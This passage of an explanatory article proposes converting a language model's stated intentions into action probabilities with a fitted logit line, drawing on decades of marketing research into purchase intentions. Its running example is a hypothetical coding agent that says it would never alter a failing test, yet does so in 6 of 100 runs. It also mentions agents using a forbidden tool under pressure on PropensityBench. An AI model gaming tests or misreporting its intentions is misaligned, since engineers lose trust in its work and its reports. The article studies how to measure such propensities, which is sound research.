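# Converting a language model's stated intentions into probabilities of action with a fitted logit mapping

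## What is being predicted, and from what

Language models do not always do what they say they would do. One proposed method still uses their stated intentions to forecast their actions. Someone asks a model what it would do in a range of situations, observes what it does in them, and fits a curve that converts the answers into probabilities of action. They then apply the curve to situations where only the answer is available. Market researchers have long done the same with surveys that ask shoppers whether they intend to buy a product.

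In a hypothetical case, a company repairs faulty software with a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. An engineer asks the agent whether it would ever make a failing test pass by altering the test instead of repairing the program. The agent answers that there is no chance. The engineer then gives it one such repair job 100 times, each time from a fresh start, and it alters the test in 6 of the runs.

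The answer was wrong, but it may still be useful. If this agent consistently takes the action about 6 percent of the time after saying "no chance" and about 20 percent of the time after saying "a small chance", then an engineer who hears "no chance" about a job that nobody has run yet can forecast a probability of about 6 percent.

### The action as a rate over repeated runs

The agent can do different things on the same job because a language model generates text by drawing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) defines the probability of a choice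 as the share of runs that would end in that choice if the same prompt and settings were repeated without limit.

"The probability that the agent alters the test" has the same meaning here. A *situation* is one specified setup, with its instructions, task, tools and pressures, in which the model can take the action or not. The *action rate* is the share of repeated runs of one situation in which the model takes the action. A tighter deadline makes a new situation with its own action rate. The *base rate* is the average action rate over a set of situations. Six in 100 is only a rough estimate of the action rate, since a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 13 percent could plausibly produce that count.

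For a one-line choice between two brands of diapers, Sun and Zhang show that an engineer can read the probability of an action off the model's internal numbers, which takes far fewer runs than counting how often the model acts. This is harder for an agent that reasons at length before acting, because the numbers change as it writes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stopped agents at many points in their reasoning and measured which action the model would choose if it had to answer then. The action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final quarter, and the favoured action changed six times per decision on average. The action rate therefore has to describe whole runs, from the start of the situation to the act.

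Each run also has to begin in a new session. A *session is* one conversation, in which the model can see everything said earlier. Earlier decisions in a session affect later ones, so ten decisions in one session don't count as ten runs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models make ten decisions in a row, with instructions to pick a named action with probability one third. If the decisions were independent, about 12 of 48 such sequences would contain exactly three picks of that action. Gemma 4 picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences.

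### Stated intentions and four things that resemble them

A *stated intention* is what a model says it would do in a described situation, in words ("no chance") or as a probability ("2 percent"). Four other kinds of statement are easy to take for it. The coding agent could make all five about the same failing test:

| Kind of statement | What the agent might say |
|---|---|
| Stated intention | "In that situation I would not alter the test." |
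| Forecast of its own behaviour | "If you ran me on this job 100 times, I would expect about 5 runs with an altered test." |
| Preference | "I would rather report a failed repair than hand over an altered test." |
| Professed value | "Honesty about test results matters a great deal to me." |
| Confidence in being able to do something | "I am 90 percent sure that I can repair this program." |

An agent that alters the test in 6 of 100 runs could say all of this without contradicting itself. Confidence is the least directly related to the action, since it concerns whether the agent can take the honest route, which affects the temptation to cheat but does not settle what the agent does. Even where confidence should be most informative, it is an unreliable guide to action. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that all seven models it tested acted at odds with their estimated confidence,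 sometimes by a wide margin.

Preferences and values leave out most of the situation. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model puts forward when the prompt is general, and revealed preferences, the pattern in its decisions when the scenario is concrete. An experiment by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, shows how much the missing detail matters. They gave 11 models questionnaires about intentions and attitudes tied to a particular task, such as the intention to turn over cards carefully in a given card game, and others about broad personality traits, such as being cautious. Stated intentions correlated with behaviour in the same conversation at +0.22 on a risk-taking task and +0.47 on one about giving in to pressure, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.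 On a third task, about honesty, stated attitudes correlated with behaviour at +0.67. The trait items never correlated with behaviour above +0.07 on any of the three tasks.

Intentions and forecasts are the hardest to tell apart, since both can be given as a number. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) separates them with two prompts about the same dilemma. One asks the model for its probabilities of taking action A or action B, while the other tells it that it will soon reason through the dilemma and asks it to predict what it will conclude. But a model asked for a forecast may not give one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would take a certain action, using the words "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you," and 72 percent of the answers were exactly 0. When they replaced "you" with a generic AI agent and left the rest of the description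 unchanged, the share of zeros fell to 49 percent. They conclude that models answer the "would you" question with a statement of policy and the generic question with an estimate of how often something happens.

The method does not depend on whether the agent has intentions in the way a person does. Sun and Zhang use the word "belief" for a set of token probabilities and take no position on whether models believe anything, and "intention" can be used in the same way. The method needs a statement that varies with behaviour, and the relationship can be negative, since a curve that slopes downwards could still use it to predict behaviour. In a test of implicit bias, Kocielnik and colleagues found that the more strongly a model stated an intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting tended to be (a correlation of -0.59, and -0.66 when question and task came in separate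 sessions).

A fitted curve is only useful if the model's answers vary. On PropensityBench, which tests whether agents will use a forbidden tool under increasing pressure, Blandfort and Pawar got the same flat denial from every model in every condition. If the coding agent says "no chance" about every job, the engineer can learn the base rate from the runs, but the answers add no information.

### Odds and logits

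A straight line fitted to percentages can go below 0 or above 100, so the usual remedy is to convert them to a scale without limits. If *p* is the probability of an event, its *odds* are p / (1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The *logit*, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
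| 10 percent | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50 percent | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |
| 90 percent | 9 (9 to 1) | 2.20 |
| 99 percent | 99 (99 to 1) | 4.60 |

The logit scale has no upper or lower limit, and it treats an event and its opposite symmetrically. It also stretches out the regions near 0 and 100 percent, where small differences matter most. A move from 1 to 2 percent, which doubles a risk, covers 0.70 on the scale, compared with 0.04 for a move from 50 to 51 percent. The drawback is that a probability of exactly 0 has no logit, so in the invented case someone has to replace the agent's "no chance" with a small positive number before applying any formula.

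The proposed curve is a straight line on this scale:

logit(action probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

The intercept *a* sets the general level of the forecasts, and the slope *b* sets how much they change with the stated probability. If a = 0 and b = 1, the forecast equals the stated probability. If b = 0, every situation gets the same forecast.

### Level and order

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that forecast probabilities match how often events happen, so about 20 percent of the events given a 20 percent forecast occur. *Discrimination* means that events with higher forecasts happen more often than events with lower ones.

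Two hypothetical weather forecasters, Ada and Ben, work in a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100. Ada forecasts a 20 percent chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 90 percent before every rainy day and 70 percent before every dry one. His probabilities are far too high on average, but he always gives rainy days a higher probability than dry ones, so a listener who notices the pattern can tell when it will rain.

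A fitted line can correct Ben's forecasts, which are in a useful order but at the wrong level, but it can't help with Ada's, which have no useful order. Real corrections are more modest than Ben's. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) applied one to predictions of whether workers at three firms would stay for 90 days. The average gap between predicted and observed retention fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at the first firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at the second, and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third. Language models can resemble Ben when they judge their own work. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that many open models separate their right answers from their wrong ones well, but the confidence they report is badly off in level. Whether models resemble Ben or Ada when they say what they would *do* is a separate question, and the method's prospects depend mostly on the answer.

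### Four premises

The case for the method can be set out as an argument that needs all of its premises:

1. It is possible to measure the statement without changing the action.
2. The statement carries information about the action.
3. A straight line in log-odds describes the relation between them well enough.
4. The relation holds where nobody has observed the action.

If all four are true, then putting a new statement through the fitted line yields a usable probability.

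Premise 1 fails easily if the engineer asks the question and sets the task in the same session. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's wrong answers. Stated intention and behaviour correlated at +0.47 when the questionnaire was still in view, but at −0.07 when the two were measured in separate sessions. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly steady between the two arrangements while their behaviour changed, so asking the questions had apparently changed the behaviour, and an engineer who fitted a line to the same-session data would have measured that effect.

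Separate sessions are the obvious solution, but they make premise 2 harder to satisfy. Statements that a model makes while carrying out an action can be very informative about it. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), where language models bid in auctions, the dollar amounts in their plans correlated with their later bids at 0.97 to 0.99. But such a plan is part of carrying out the action, so nobody can collect it without starting the action. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models outside the task, giving them only a description of the situation, the correlation between statements and actions averaged +0.04 across nine evaluations. It rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test items.

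Sun and Zhang collected data close to what the method requires. They had a model choose between diaper brands 1,000 times at each of 16 prices, and separately asked it for the probability that it would choose each brand. As the price of Pampers rose, the model chose Pampers in a smaller share of runs, but its stated probability of doing so stayed between 0.42 and 0.49. A line fitted to map such a narrow range onto the whole demand curve would magnify any random variation in the stated probabilities.

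Premise 3 is the least demanding of the four, and success on it is easy to overrate. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted this sort of curve to the confidence that models express when they label texts. In one case the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.464 to 0.020, a large correction to the level of confidence. But Ada would score just as well by announcing the base rate every time, so a small gap after fitting is no evidence for premise 2.

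Premise 4 matters most in practice, because the line is only needed where the action rate is unknown. Results from forecasting outside events give some reason for caution. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a slope of about 1.73 from earlier work, meant to correct language models' tendency to hedge towards 50 percent, and applied it to a new set of forecasts. The average squared error rose slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which fitted its own line, also tried a separate adjustment for each source of questions, because its model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. If the right intercept differs between kinds of question, it may well differ between kinds of task for a coding agent.

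As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted this line between a language model's stated intentions and its action rates, so premises 3 and 4 are conjectures for that use. The nearest attempt is a side analysis by Blandfort and Pawar, who used part of their data to learn whether to flip the direction of a model's answers and how to rescale them, then tested the result on the rest. For direct self-reports, the average correlation fell from +0.08 to +0.04. Other work covers only part of the method. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares self-description with behaviour in 24 models and finds that three quarters of them overestimate their own altruism, but it doesn't fit a curve to the difference. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) fits a curve to how models behave on test items rated for a given tendency, but it doesn't use the models'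 stated intentions.

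## How marketing turns purchase intentions into purchase probabilities

Market researchers have converted purchase intentions into probabilities for more than half a century. Their standard question is how likely someone is to buy a product within a given number of months. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, lists the usual five answers: "definitely will buy", "probably will buy", "may or may not buy", "probably will not buy" and "definitely will not buy". In one study, 70 to 90 percent of the clients of market research firms said they regularly measure and use purchase intentions.

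### Fixed weights

The quickest way to turn survey answers into a sales forecast is to give each answer a fixed weight, an assumed probability of buying. Suppose a firm uses weights of 75, 25, 10, 5 and 2 percent, from the most favourable answer to the least, and surveys 1,000 people. If 100 of them say "definitely will", 200 "probably will", 300 "may or may not", 200 "probably will not" and 200 "definitely will not", the firm forecasts 75 + 50 + 30 + 10 + 4 = 169 buyers. Much of the method's appeal is that the firm never has to go back and ask people what they bought.

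Those weights are invented, but firms do use such weights, and they vary between firms. In a 1989 article, Jamieson and Bass compared models and methods for adjusting stated intentions to predict first purchases of new products. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, cite that article for describing the different conversion rates practitioners then used.

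A fixed weight for each answer doesn't work, because the same answer doesn't always go with about the same purchase rate. Juster (1966), in *Empirical Evidence*, analysed a 1964 US survey in which 11 percent of the households that reported no plan to buy a car bought one within six months. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, used a survey from late 1989 in which only 9 of 905 such households, or 1 percent, bought one within a year. The two surveys asked different questions and may not have counted the same kinds of car. Even so, applying the older survey's weight for "no" to the newer survey would have overstated purchases by a factor of about ten.

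The weight for "yes" is no more stable. Among households that told interviewers in January 1987 that they would buy a personal computer within six months, 72 percent had bought one by the end of the year, according to Sun and Morwitz's figures. Among those that planned to buy one in the following six months, 38 percent had. In the 1964 survey, 42 percent of the households that would "definitely" buy a car within six months did so, compared with 57 percent of the "probably" group and 50 percent of the "maybe" group. The groups were tiny, so the order may be an accident. People also state lower purchase intentions in mail and online surveys than in person, according to *New Concepts Benefit From Wider Testing*, by the research company Ipsos. A firm that switched from in-person to online surveys and kept its old weights would therefore forecast lower sales even if demand had not changed.

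### Asking for a probability

Juster, an economist, suspected the question. A household with a 30 percent chance of buying a car will quite reasonably say that it has no plan to buy one, and there are a great many households like that. In *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, Juster (1966) writes the overall purchase rate *x* as

x = p × r + (1 − p) × s

where *p* is the share of households that intend to buy, *r* is their purchase rate and *s* is the purchase rate of everyone else. In the 1964 survey, if households that answered "don't know" count as intenders, p was about 0.24, r about 0.37 and s about 0.11. Intenders therefore contributed about 9 percentage points to the purchase rate and non-intenders about 8. Households with no stated plan made 32 of the 67 car purchases. Non-intenders also tend to account for most of the change in purchases from one period to the next, so a forecaster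 who treats s as a constant misses the part of sales that moves.

As a remedy, Juster tested asking people for the probability itself. In July 1964 the US Census Bureau surveyed about 800 households again, a few days after they had answered its regular survey of buying plans, and asked what the prospects were that someone in the family would buy a car in the next 6, 12 or 24 months. Respondents chose from a card with eleven points, on which 0 stood for "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", 5 for "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" and 10 for "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". They first practiced on questions of less interest. In late January 1965 interviewers went back to find out what the households had bought.

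The card had a number at every point because the bureau had already tried a scale with a figure only at the midpoint ("50-50") and descriptions such as "somewhat better than even chance" at the other points. In that pilot, in a Detroit suburb, far too many people chose the midpoint. The excess disappeared once every point had its own odds. Another team had given 97 households a card labelled "Plan-o-meter" and asked how firm their plans were. The answers clustered at the three labelled points. Juster thought this experiment had again measured plans rather than probabilities, since a household without a plan had to answer zero whatever its chances of buying.

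The new scale was much better than the question about plans for identifying buyers. Households with a definite, probable or possible plan to buy within a year made 37 percent of the car purchases, while households that gave any probability above zero for the next 24 months made 88 percent. The difference is clearest among the 300 households that had reported no plan. The 180 that also gave a probability of zero for all three periods bought 8 cars, a rate of 4 percent, while the other 120 bought 24, a rate of 20 percent. Juster also found that, among households that had given the same probability, answers about plans added little to predictions of who would buy a car. The results for household appliances were less clear.

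Discrimination improved, but calibration was still poor. The average stated probability of buying a car within six months was 12 percent, but 17 percent of households bought one. The gap would probably have been wider if strikes in October and November 1964 had not left new cars in short supply. People who chose zero for the six-month period still made 28 of the 67 purchases, so their answer was too low as a probability, although it was still informative, like the coding agent's "no chance".

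Juster also saw that errors at the two ends of the scale would run in opposite directions. Unforeseen events can only make a household that is certain to buy less likely to do so, and can only make a household at zero more likely to. Mistakes in answering have the same effect. So even when the average stated probability is right, purchase rates should fall below the stated probabilities at the top of the scale and rise above them at the bottom. On a graph of purchase rates against stated probabilities, the points follow a line flatter than the diagonal.

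### Morrison's model

In 1979 Donald Morrison modeled this flattening mathematically. His model starts with a *true intention*, the probability at the time of the survey that a person will buy. True intentions vary from person to person according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is μ = α / (α + β).

The *stated intention* is a noisy reading of the true one. On a scale from 0 to n, the answer behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads equals the true intention. Someone with a true intention of 60 percent will often answer 6 on a ten-step scale, but sometimes 4 or 8. A researcher who sees only the answer *k* should therefore hedge towards the average, and the best estimate of the true intention is

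(α + k) / (α + β + n)

After the survey, life goes on. With probability ρ something happens that changes the person's mind, such as a lost job or a broken-down car, and the person draws a new true intention at random from the same distribution. The researcher can't know what the new one is, so the best estimate for a person who has changed is simply μ. That makes the expected intention at the time of purchase

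(1 − ρ) × (α + k) / (α + β + n) + ρ × μ

Finally, the whole population may overstate or understate its purchases because of how people answer surveys, or because the economy or a promotion shifts everyone's purchases in the same direction. Morrison corrected for this systematic bias by subtracting a constant from every forecast, equal to the average intention minus the share of people who buy.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 4, so the average intention is 20 percent. The scale has ten steps, a quarter of people change their minds, and the population overstates by 5 percentage points.

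| Stated intention | Estimated true intention | Allowing for changes of mind | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 7 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| 80 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent | 45 percent |

The last column is 5 percent plus half the stated intention, which is a straight line. Morrison's line is straight in probabilities, while the mapping proposed for language models is straight in log-odds, but both have an intercept and a slope. Bias moves the intercept. Noisy answers and changes of mind both flatten the slope, and purchase data alone can't separate them, since a slope of one half could come from noisy answers and few changes of mind, or from accurate answers and many changes of mind.

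One way to separate them is to ask the same people twice before anything has time to change. If Morrison is right about the noise, the correlation between the two sets of answers should equal n / (α + β + n), or 0.67 in the example. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, ran this kind of test with new product ideas and a seven-point scale, and found about as much consistency as the model predicts. Repeating the question is easier with a language model, because an engineer can ask it in a hundred new sessions. Averaging the answers removes most of this kind of noise.

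Kalwani and Silk also found that the relation between intentions and purchases was a straight line for durable goods, such as cars. For branded packaged goods, such as a particular soap, they found a threshold, and two joined line segments with different slopes fit the data better than one line. They suspected that people's answers about these purchases had a different kind of systematic error. Since the shape can differ between kinds of product, one shape may not fit every action a coding agent might take.

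### Who changes their mind

In Morrison's model, people who change their minds draw a new intention from the same distribution as before, so the average intention stays the same. The model can therefore explain a gap between average intention and purchases only through the bias constant. *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to change. It gives intenders and non-intenders separate switching probabilities, so the gap can arise even if people have no general tendency to exaggerate.

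Suppose for simplicity that everyone is certain, with 20 percent of people intending to buy and 80 percent not, and that anyone who switches draws a new intention from that same 20–80 mix. If half of the intenders and a tenth of the non-intenders switch, switching removes buyers equal to 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 percent of the population and adds 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.6 percent. Purchases come to 13.6 percent, below the stated 20. If we swap the two switching probabilities, purchases come to 26.4 percent. Stated intentions are therefore too high when intenders are more likely to switch than non-intenders, and too low in the opposite case. In Juster's car data, stated intentions came to 12 percent and purchases to 17 percent. By this account, the buyers were mostly people whose old car gave out or whose income went up.

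The extreme cases, 4 and 36 percent in this example, occur when one group always switches and the other never does. Bemmaor derived such bounds for real surveys and found that actual purchases fell within them, except for new products and business markets. Bounds this wide are easy to satisfy, so the exceptions are more informative than the successes.

All of these models give the same forecast to everyone who gave the same answer. Sun and Morwitz built a model that makes forecasts for individual households. It estimates each household's true intention from facts such as its income, its occupation and the age of its car. It then treats the stated intention as the higher of the true intention and an unrelated answer, to represent people who say yes for no good reason. The purchase depends on the true intention and on anything that has changed since the survey. Even allowing for those changes,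 true intention and purchase are only partly correlated (0.73 for cars and 0.54 for computers). Households overstated their intention to buy a car about 5 percent of the time. For computers, which were then new and fashionable, there was a 13 percent chance that a household would say it was going to buy in the second half of the year when it had no intention of buying.

They fitted the model to 2,000 households surveyed about cars in late 1988 and then forecast the purchases of 1,000 others surveyed a year later.

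| | 95 households that intended to buy | 905 households that did not | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual buyers | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Morrison's model | 38 | 114 | 152 |
| Bemmaor's model | 52 | 43 | 95 |
| Sun and Morwitz's model | 43 | 10 | 53 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the people who said no. Morrison's model does well on the intenders but still forecasts three times too many sales, because a small error in the purchase rate of the 905 households that said no affects the total more than a large error in the rate of the 95 intenders. Forecasts of rare misbehaviour from a language model's denials will probably have the same problem, since most of the answers will be denials. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it had data on income and cars that the older models can't use, and because Sun and Morwitz did not try the simplest alternative, reusing the previous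 year's purchase rate for each answer.

### What an honest yes or no can tell

The models so far attribute the gap between stated intentions and purchases to noise, bias or changes of mind. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989) asked how large the gap would be if people answered perfectly. Suppose every respondent knows the exact probability that they will do something, is honest, and has to answer yes or no. The best answer is yes if the probability is above one half and no if it is below. If everyone's probability is 51 percent, they all say yes and about half of them do it, although nobody has made a mistake or lied.

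A perfect yes therefore means only that the probability of acting is between 50 and 100 percent, and a perfect no means that it is between 0 and 50 percent. For a whole population, the share who act can be anywhere from half the share who said yes to 50 percentage points above that half. If 40 percent say yes, between 20 and 70 percent will act, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range.

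Manski compared these bounds with a survey of Americans who had left high school in 1972. In the autumn of 1973, 43 percent of the young men expected to be taking academic courses a year later, and 33 percent did, which was within the bounds of 22 and 72 percent. The bounds failed for vocational courses. Seventeen percent of the men expected to take one, which put the lower bound at 9 percent, but only 5 percent did. Only 16 percent of those who had said yes followed through, compared with at least 50 percent if they had been perfect forecasters. Real answers can therefore be less accurate than the bounds assume, and the bounds are wide even for perfect forecasters. The bounds also assume that no single event affects everyone at once. A strike at the car factories could push purchases outside them even if every household had answered perfectly.

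By this reasoning, the coding agent that alters the test in 6 of 100 runs would have been right to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. Its actual answer, "no chance", was a false claim about a probability. Juster's solution is to ask people for probabilities. If they report them well, the average of their reports equals the share who will act, and no bounds are needed. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also recommended asking for probabilities, based on purchase data, but expected that a conversion scale would still be needed. For surveys that use verbal categories, Das, Dominitz and van Soest, in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, extended Manski's bounds from yes-or-no answers to several ordered ones.

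Manski also separates two questions that pollsters tend to mix up. "For whom do you expect to vote?" asks voters to predict a choice they will make later, when they know more, while "For whom would you vote if the election were held today?" asks them to choose now. A voter's honest answers can differ if, for example, their favourite candidate is about to have a medical examination that might reveal a serious illness. Manski prefers the question about expectations for predicting behaviour, because interpreting answers to the second question requires knowing how the person makes decisions. Blandfort and Pawar found that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy, which suggests that the distinction matters for language models as well.

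### Intentions against past sales

A forecast based on converted intentions may be accurate but still useless if a simpler method is just as accurate. For an established product, the simple method is to assume that next year's sales will resemble this year's. Armstrong and colleagues tested intentions against that benchmark on four data sets: French car purchases from the late 1970s and the 1980s, American car purchases from 1961 to 1965 and from 1987 to 1989, and American subscriptions to wireless telephone service from 1993 to 1996. They used last period's sales as the benchmark for cars, and added half of the past growth rate for wireless service because that market was growing.

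They converted the intentions in four ways. One method took the previous period's purchase rate for each answer and applied it to the new answers. Another did the same with only two groups, intenders and non-intenders, which gives steadier rates but loses detail. The "average intentions" method followed Morrison in subtracting last period's bias from the average stated intention. The "adjusted average" used Bemmaor's separate switching probabilities. They also averaged the forecasts from the different methods with equal weights. The table gives the average error of each as a fraction of the error from assuming no change in sales, so lower is better.

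| Method | US cars, 1987–89 | US cars, 1961–65 | French cars | US wireless, six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rate for each answer | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Rates for two groups | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Average intentions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted average | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Combination | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

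Every method beat past sales on every data set, and the combination cut the error by about a third. In France, it missed the number of buyers by 2.3 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the benchmark. These are modest gains on a benchmark that was already good, and the two American car series had only three and four forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues had also picked products for which they expected intentions to work. Each method took its correction from the period just before, when the same sort of respondents had answered the same question, so this was a very easy test of whether corrections transfer.

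Lee, Elango and Schnaars had come to the opposite conclusion in 1997. They found that past sales gave better forecasts than the buying plans for cars and houses that the Conference Board, an American business research group, collects every month. Armstrong and colleagues tried to settle the matter by swapping methods, and found that the difference came from the data. Past sales still gave better forecasts when they applied their own average intentions method to the other team's six series, and intentions still gave better forecasts when they applied the other team's method to their own data.

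Armstrong and colleagues offer several explanations for why their results differ from those of Lee and colleagues. The Conference Board question allowed only "yes", "no" and "maybe". Its sample of about 3,000 households a month is small for purchases that few households make in any half-year. Most importantly, the Conference Board never went back to its respondents, so Lee and colleagues had to compare one group's intentions with sales to the whole country. Armstrong and colleagues had intentions and purchases from the same people. Asking people about a purchase can make them more likely to buy, which could have made their intentions look more accurate. But for wireless service, Armstrong and colleagues also checked against subscription data from other households and from the whole market, and intentions still gave better forecasts. This evidence doesn't show which difference mattered, and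 they asked for more studies, but it does fit the idea that a conversion needs statements and actions from the same source.

### When intentions predict well, and products without a history

Averages over many kinds of behaviour hide a wide spread. Sun and Morwitz cite a review that put the average correlation between intention and behaviour at 0.53, and another that found 0.76 for durable goods. Armstrong and colleagues list six conditions under which intentions should be useful:

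- the event is important to the person;
- the person has a plan;
- the person is able to carry it out;
- new information is unlikely to change the plan before the forecast date;
- the survey reaches whoever makes the decision;
- that person answers truthfully.

Buying a car meets most of these conditions. Armstrong and colleagues expected wireless service to meet them less well, because it took less planning and the market was changing fast, yet intentions reduced forecast error by about as much for wireless service as for cars. So the conditions are sensible but not well tested. A coding agent would have trouble meeting the ones about plans, because it has no plan for a job it has not yet seen, and its favoured action may change several times before it acts.

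A new product has no past purchases from which to compute a conversion rate, so firms borrow one from similar products or from industry norms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the forecast then depends on how much the rates vary among products that look similar. They had no evidence on this, since all of their methods need past purchases. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people carry out their intentions less often for really new products than for improved versions of familiar ones, and that the difference grows with time after the survey. A rate borrowed from an improved version of a familiar product would therefore be too high for a really new one.

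Sun and Morwitz recommend a small pilot study that records both intentions and purchases or, failing that, fitting the model to data on a closely related product. They also tried forecasting without purchase data. They assumed that income, occupation and the other variables affect purchases exactly as they affect intentions, and set the correlation between intention and purchase at 0.53, the figure from the published review. The forecasts were nearly as good as those made with purchase data. The model predicted that 44 of the 95 households that intended to buy a car would buy one, and 42 did. But they had also tried correlations of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92, and they reported the results for 0.53 because it gave the best predictions for both products. A firm about to launch a new product would have no purchase data to help it choose the correlation.

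## The logit mapping and how to fit it

With a large enough correction for bias, Morrison's line forecasts a negative chance of purchase for people who say no. The logit mapping avoids this by working in log-odds. If *s* is the stated probability and *p* the probability of action, the model is

logit(p) = a + b × logit(s)

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × logit(s)))

### What the intercept and slope do

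The formula is easier to interpret in odds:

p / (1 − p) = e^a × (s / (1 − s))^b

The slope raises the stated odds to a power, and the intercept then multiplies the result by a constant. An intercept of −0.69 halves the odds in every situation. It turns a stated 50 percent into 33 percent, and a stated 2 percent into about 1 percent. The effect of the slope is clearest when the intercept is zero:

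| Stated probability | Forecast if b = 0.5 | Forecast if b = 1 | Forecast if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 10 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent | 98.8 percent |
| 99 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent | 99.99 percent |

When the intercept is zero, a slope of one half takes the square root of the stated odds. A statement of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, whose square root is about 1 to 10, or 9 percent. Any slope between 0 and 1 shrinks every logit towards zero, which is 50 percent, and moves extreme statements furthest because their logits are largest in magnitude. Noisy answers and changes of mind both produce such slopes, as in Morrison's model. If the intercept is not zero, the forecasts move towards the point where statement and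 forecast agree, logit(s) = a / (1 − b), which can be far from 50 percent.

In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2023) represent the hypothesis that a forecaster is already well calibrated by setting a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. They apply the same logit mapping to forecasts from people and machines.

A slope above 1 corrects forecasts that are too cautious. In *BRcal*, Guthrie and Franck (2024) fitted the line to a website's forecasts of home wins in a season of professional ice hockey. They got an intercept of −0.06 and a slope of 1.40, which turn a 70 percent forecast into 76 percent. The slope should be near zero when the statements contain no information. When Guthrie and Franck replaced the forecasts with random numbers, the fitted line put the probability of a home win close to 53 percent for every game, which was the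 share of games that home teams won.

A steep slope magnifies everything, including errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the borrowed slope of 1.73 raised the error slightly. The forecasts for a question and its negation should add up to 100 percent, and the slope also increased the average squared inconsistency between them by 61 percent.

### Fitting the line to counts

Suppose that in situation *i* the model states a probability s_i and then takes the action in k_i of n_i runs. Converting each observed action rate into a logit and fitting a line through the points by least squares has two problems. The logit is undefined for a situation in which the model never takes the action, and the fit gives 1 action in 10 runs as much weight as 100 in 1,000.

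Maximum likelihood avoids both problems. For any choice of a and b, the formula gives a probability p_i for each situation, and the chance of seeing exactly the observed counts is proportional to the product of p_i^k_i × (1 − p_i)^(n_i − k_i) over all situations. The logarithm of that product is

log-likelihood = sum over situations of [k_i × ln p_i + (n_i − k_i) × ln(1 − p_i)]

The best-fitting a and b are the pair that maximizes this sum. Finding them is ordinary logistic regression with logit(s) as the only predictor, so any statistics package can do it. There is no closed formula for a and b, so the software has to search for them. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) proves that the negative log-likelihood is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, so the search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

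At the best fit, two equations hold. With x_i for logit(s_i), they are

sum of k_i = sum of n_i × p_i

sum of k_i × x_i = sum of n_i × p_i × x_i

The first equation sets the forecast number of actions equal to the observed number. A fitted line's average forecast therefore always matches the observed rate of action on the data used to fit it, even if the statements do not help predict actions.

The fit can fail on small data sets. If the model acts in every run above some stated probability and in none below it, a steeper line always fits better, so the slope grows without limit. John Platt, who popularised this kind of fit in machine learning, prevented this by replacing the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme values. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), each run with the action counts as (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and each run without it counts as 1 / (N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋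 are the numbers of runs with and without the action. If the model acts in 6 of 100 runs, these values are 0.875 and 0.010.

### A worked example with household appliances

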